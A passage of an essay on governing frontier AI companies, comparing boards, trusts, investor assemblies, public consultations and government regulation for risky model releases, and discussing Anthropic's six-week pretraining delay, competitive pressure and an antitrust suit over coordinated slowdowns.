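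| Who can veto a risky decision | The board | The independent directors, on the social mission | The foundation's safety committee | The board, since the trust can act only through directors |
| Who can sue over the mission | Shareholders | The independent directors and Unilever fought each other in court | Shareholders over the business, and usually only directors and attorneys general over the foundation | Shareholders over the board, and the company or large, long-term shareholders over the trust |
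| Whose values prevail in a conflict | The largest investors' | Unilever's, because it controlled operations | The foundation directors', if they are well informed and key staff don't revolt | Usually the founders', unless the trust's four directors oppose them and nobody overrules the trust |

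## Judging whether the result is legitimate

Somebody can win a conflict over a release without having any right to decide it. Since even a reckless release usually turns out harmless, an outsider who wants to judge its legitimacy has to look mostly at who decided and how, and can ask six questions:

- Whom did the process leave out?
- Who set the agenda, including the options on the ballot?
- What did participants learn before they decided?
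- Could the company ignore the result?
- Did it publish its reasons?
- Can anyone reverse the decision?

The first question is about input legitimacy, and the next four are mostly about throughput legitimacy. Reversibility stands in for output legitimacy, because if people can't know beforehand how good a decision is, it matters more that they can correct a bad one.

Hart and colleagues judge their own investor assembly in a similar way. They think it does well on legitimacy towards investors, because it is a random sample of them and its members deliberate. They claim less legitimacy towards the public. Investors are richer and older than voters, though more diverse than the experts who now cast the funds' votes. Hart and colleagues expect significant gaps to remain between an assembly's choices and the public's aims.

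| | Dutch pension fund's vote | OpenAI's consultation on model behaviour | Control by Anthropic's founders and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Members without a valid email address, and outsiders | People who can't read English | Users and the public, while ordinary shareholders can rarely change a result |
| Agenda | Members proposed the change, but the board wrote the options | Researchers picked the prompts | Founders and directors |
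| Information | Likely costs and risks, and for most voters other members' views | Four answers to each prompt, with little about wider dangers | Outsiders can't tell what the trustees learn |
| Power to ignore the result | None, if the board kept its promise, which it did | Complete | Limited if the trust fills its four seats, but founders and employees may be able to overrule it |
| Reasons | Published for the cap on the expansion | Published in broad terms | Published when the company chooses |
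| Reversible | Yes, though slowly | Yes, by rewriting the rules | A delay is, but an accident isn't |

The pension vote does best, mainly because the board committed itself before it knew the result. Its weak point is the agenda, because members who wanted the 10% the assembly had recommended could not vote for it.

OpenAI's consultation falls short because participants could not bind the company, but it would have been unwise to let them do so when they had compared only a few answers and heard little about misuse. A company that wants to be bound by a consultation has to inform the participants first. Anthropic's arrangement might produce better decisions than either kind of consultation if the founders and trustees are wise, but the people at risk would have to take that on faith.

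The six answers can't be added up into a score, because how much each one matters depends on the case. A pension fund that ignores outsiders when it decides how to lend 5% of its money probably does them little harm. But if an AI company leaves out the people its model might kill, good answers to the other five questions can't make up for it.

### Consultation that gives up no power

Critics of consultation say it lets a company claim the public's authority while keeping all of its own power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar complaint about outside oversight. Amodei had proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and had committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires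 it and can impose fines. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators would either be paid similar salaries by people with a stake in the company, or earn far less and eventually apply for a job there. Karpf also quotes another writer, who says that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

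The charge also applies to the investor assembly. Hart and colleagues present it as a way for the three largest fund managers to save their business model from a forced breakup. But because the assembly would only advise at first, the managers would immediately get some protection from a breakup while keeping their power until later, if they ever gave it up. Having to explain any refusal to follow the assembly's advice would put some pressure on them, because a published refusal is easier to criticize than a private one.

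Advice can also improve a decision without authorising it. The Dutch members knew things about their own priorities that the board didn't, and OpenAI's participants found places where its rules differed from what people wanted. Authority is harder to establish, and one sign of it would be the company acting against its own preference because participants insisted. OpenAI adopted the proposals that its own reviewers accepted, so its consultation doesn't provide an example of this.

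Roberto Tallarita thinks a contract can't make an AI company's promises believable, because no contract can specify which chief executive to hire or how to balance business and social needs in a particular situation. The directors' character will matter, but it is "hardly legible from the outside". He would therefore have AI companies disclose as much as listed companies do, and give outsiders both the power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to use it, though he admits the problem may have no solution.

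### The case for leaving the decision to government

Suppose the invented company did everything right. It drew an assembly from all its shareholders, let the members choose the experts, told the members everything it knew and promised to obey their decision. The assembly then voted to release the model despite a 1% chance that it would cause an $800 billion accident. The shareholders could consent to losing their own money, but they couldn't consent for a stranger in another country. Adding users and employees to the assembly, or drawing it from a random sample of the world, wouldn't fix this, because the members would still have no authority to accept a grave danger on behalf of everyone else.

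Governments also impose risks on people who disagree, but they have a better claim to do so than companies do, because citizens can vote them out, courts can restrain them, and the same rules bind everyone. On this view, no procedure inside a company can replace the law. Tallarita has little doubt that government must play a crucial role, and warns that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects many huge problems if the government can block AI models, but prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public.

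One reply is that politics is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Political institutions may also be unwilling to act, or captured. President Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation in September 2026, and Hart and Zingales are "not that sanguine" about the political process in general.

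This argument supports doing more than the law requires, but it doesn't justify releasing a dangerous model, because the absence of a law doesn't give the company consent. A company doesn't need the public's permission to test a product for six more months. Waiting does deprive users of some benefits, and a sick person might miss a treatment that the model would have helped to find. But failing to provide a benefit is different from exposing someone to a new danger, and a company with no duty to build the model can hardly have a duty to release it untested. Companies also influence politics. Karpf complains that Amodei favours the kinds of regulation that give Anthropic an advantage. A company that lobbies for weak rules can't then use their weakness as an excuse.

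Another reply is that the harm crosses borders, so an American law would leave most of the people at risk without a vote. A company can at least ask people abroad what they think, but that doesn't give them any control. An international agreement might, but companies can't make treaties, and people disagree about how necessary one is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require a deal with China.

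The third reply is that no statute can specify everything. Hart and Zingales doubt that anyone could write a regulation requiring companies to treat their workers with dignity. They add that the US Supreme Court has made some laws very difficult to pass, for instance by ruling that individuals have a constitutional right to own a gun. The reply works well for much of what a model does. For example, a legislature couldn't sensibly prescribe how a chatbot should talk to someone whose mother has just died.

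It works less well for releases, because a legislature can appoint a regulator to judge each case. Amodei himself proposes that the government should be able to block releases, and even training inside a company, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined procedure so that the decisions aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of measuring these risks is so poor. A contested judgment about a 1% risk is better made by someone who doesn't stand to gain $5 billion from one of the answers.

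### Whether competition drives out good behaviour

A company that holds back on its own also has to ask what that achieves if its rivals carry on. People often say that competition punishes good behaviour, but Hart and Zingales show that this isn't always so. They imagine a firm in a perfectly competitive market that can make Q units of a product. Each unit costs c₁ to make with a dirty technology and c₂ with a more expensive clean one. The dirty technology does a fixed amount of harm H, however much the firm makes. As long as the market price p is above c₂, a shareholder votes for clean if

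λ > (c₂ − c₁)Q / H

The price doesn't appear in the formula, because competition lowers the profit from both technologies equally. If the price falls below c₂, clean production would lose money, and the alternative to dirty production is to close. Shareholders then give up only the small profit that dirty production still earns, and they vote against it if

λ > (p − c₁)Q / H

Fiercer competition can make shareholders more willing to do the right thing. If competition took $12 billion from both of the AI company's options, early release would earn $3 billion and testing would lose $2 billion. The company could instead abandon the model and earn nothing. A shareholder would prefer abandoning the model to releasing it early if λ were above 3/8, which is lower than the original threshold of 5/8 for testing.

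Hart and Zingales list several reasons why this may not hold in practice. Managers and workers may want the company to survive for their own sake and persuade shareholders to choose the dirty option. People may also care less about ethics as they become poorer. For AI, the more important difference is that a company that releases late may lose customers to competitors. If early release earned $12 billion and testing only $4 billion, the threshold would be 1, and even a shareholder who counted harm to strangers in full would have no reason to vote for testing.

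Hart and Zingales leave a harder case unresolved. Two companies sell the same product and compete on price, and company B has already chosen the dirty technology. If company A chooses the clean technology and has higher costs, it loses the whole market to B, which may then do a great deal of damage. If A chooses the dirty technology, it makes money and may do less damage than B would have done. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do bad things yourself if others would do them anyway, but say a full analysis is beyond the scope of their paper.

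In the AI example, suppose a careless rival will release a model with a 2% chance of the accident, but only if the company waits. Early release then earns $5 billion more and cuts total expected harm from $16 billion to $8 billion. Anyone who judges only by results would release early, whatever their λ. Someone who thinks people are mainly responsible for their own actions might still refuse, because the company itself would be causing the remaining $8 billion in expected harm.

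The argument also depends on the company being right about its rival. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley explains why Anthropic might rationally refuse to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals. If they all do, most of them must be wrong, yet they all have a reason to hurry.

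### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei thinks that one company's restraint can spread, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The evidence that restraint spreads this way is mostly his own account.

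Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model is a recent test. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that it would extend if necessary. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The main reasons of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

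The passage StanislavKrym quotes says only that "we" made the decision, without mentioning the board, the founders or the trust. So although the delay does well on published reasons and reversibility, it does badly on who took part. That matters less than it would for a release, since the delay doesn't put the people who had no say at greater risk.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used a model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. They think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The group expects this wait to have a larger effect. If the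 promise stayed in force while AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous AI model during the wait, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from a single forecasting model of an unprecedented process, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

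A delay of two or three days doesn't make the decision pointless, because Anthropic wanted better security and alignment for its own model, and six weeks of work could provide that even if nobody else noticed. But outsiders can't easily check this. Another commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to other work, as it might have anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

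### Slowing down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem that companies face when each decides alone. Suppose two companies each have a model ready. If both test, each earns $10 billion. If only one releases early, it earns $15 billion and the other earns $4 billion. If both release early, each earns $8 billion. Each company earns more by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had tested.

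Many people in the industry share this view. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace.

The two companies could also agree to test. But the agreement would raise their profits, and customers would have to wait six months for both models. Competition law exists to prevent deals in which rivals benefit at their customers' expense, and it doesn't readily distinguish a deal made for safety from other such deals.

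On 18 September 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their case relies largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, publicly supported his proposals. The complaint also cites the employees' statement from July. A court would have to decide whether public support for an idea amounts to an agreement.

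The plaintiffs object to a private deal that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Under their position, each company in the example could still test alone, which would cost it $4 billion if its rival releases, but the two couldn't make the agreement that would make testing profitable for both.

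Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver before starting. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. His worry is reasonable, since a private agreement would let the companies decide how much risk the public bears and how long customers wait. A legal requirement to test would solve the same problem without a deal between rivals, and people outside the industry could see and challenge it.

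### Who should settle which question

Whether a company may settle a question itself depends mainly on who could suffer serious harm and whether they can avoid it. If the only people affected can go elsewhere, the company may decide by itself. If the question is how to use the owners' money, or which of several reasonable values a product should reflect, the company should ask the people concerned. The company needs law when the decision could do grave and irreversible harm to people who can't refuse, or when restraint works only if rivals show it too.

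| Question | Why | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How blunt the model's answers are | Users can change the setting or leave | The company |
| How the model handles disputed moral and political topics | Reasonable people disagree, and the answers affect more than one user | Users and the public, through a process the company can't simply ignore |
| How much profit to give up for more safety than the law requires | The money is the owners', and the extra safety puts nobody else in danger | Shareholders |
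| The highest chance of a catastrophe that a release may carry | Strangers bear the risk and nobody can undo it | Law |
| How long to wait before using a new model to build better ones | One company's wait achieves little if others don't follow | Law, and eventually international agreement |

Companies have a reason to misclassify questions. For example, a board that wants to release a model can call the release date a commercial matter. Outside evaluators should therefore be able to say that a release could cause a catastrophe, and their judgment should be enough to take the decision away from the company.

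If no law sets a limit, a company can borrow one from an industry that governments already regulate. Under the British guideline for industrial accidents, the invented company should test its model, even if every shareholder would rather not. If a law set a limit that permitted the limited release, the shareholders should choose between that release and waiting.
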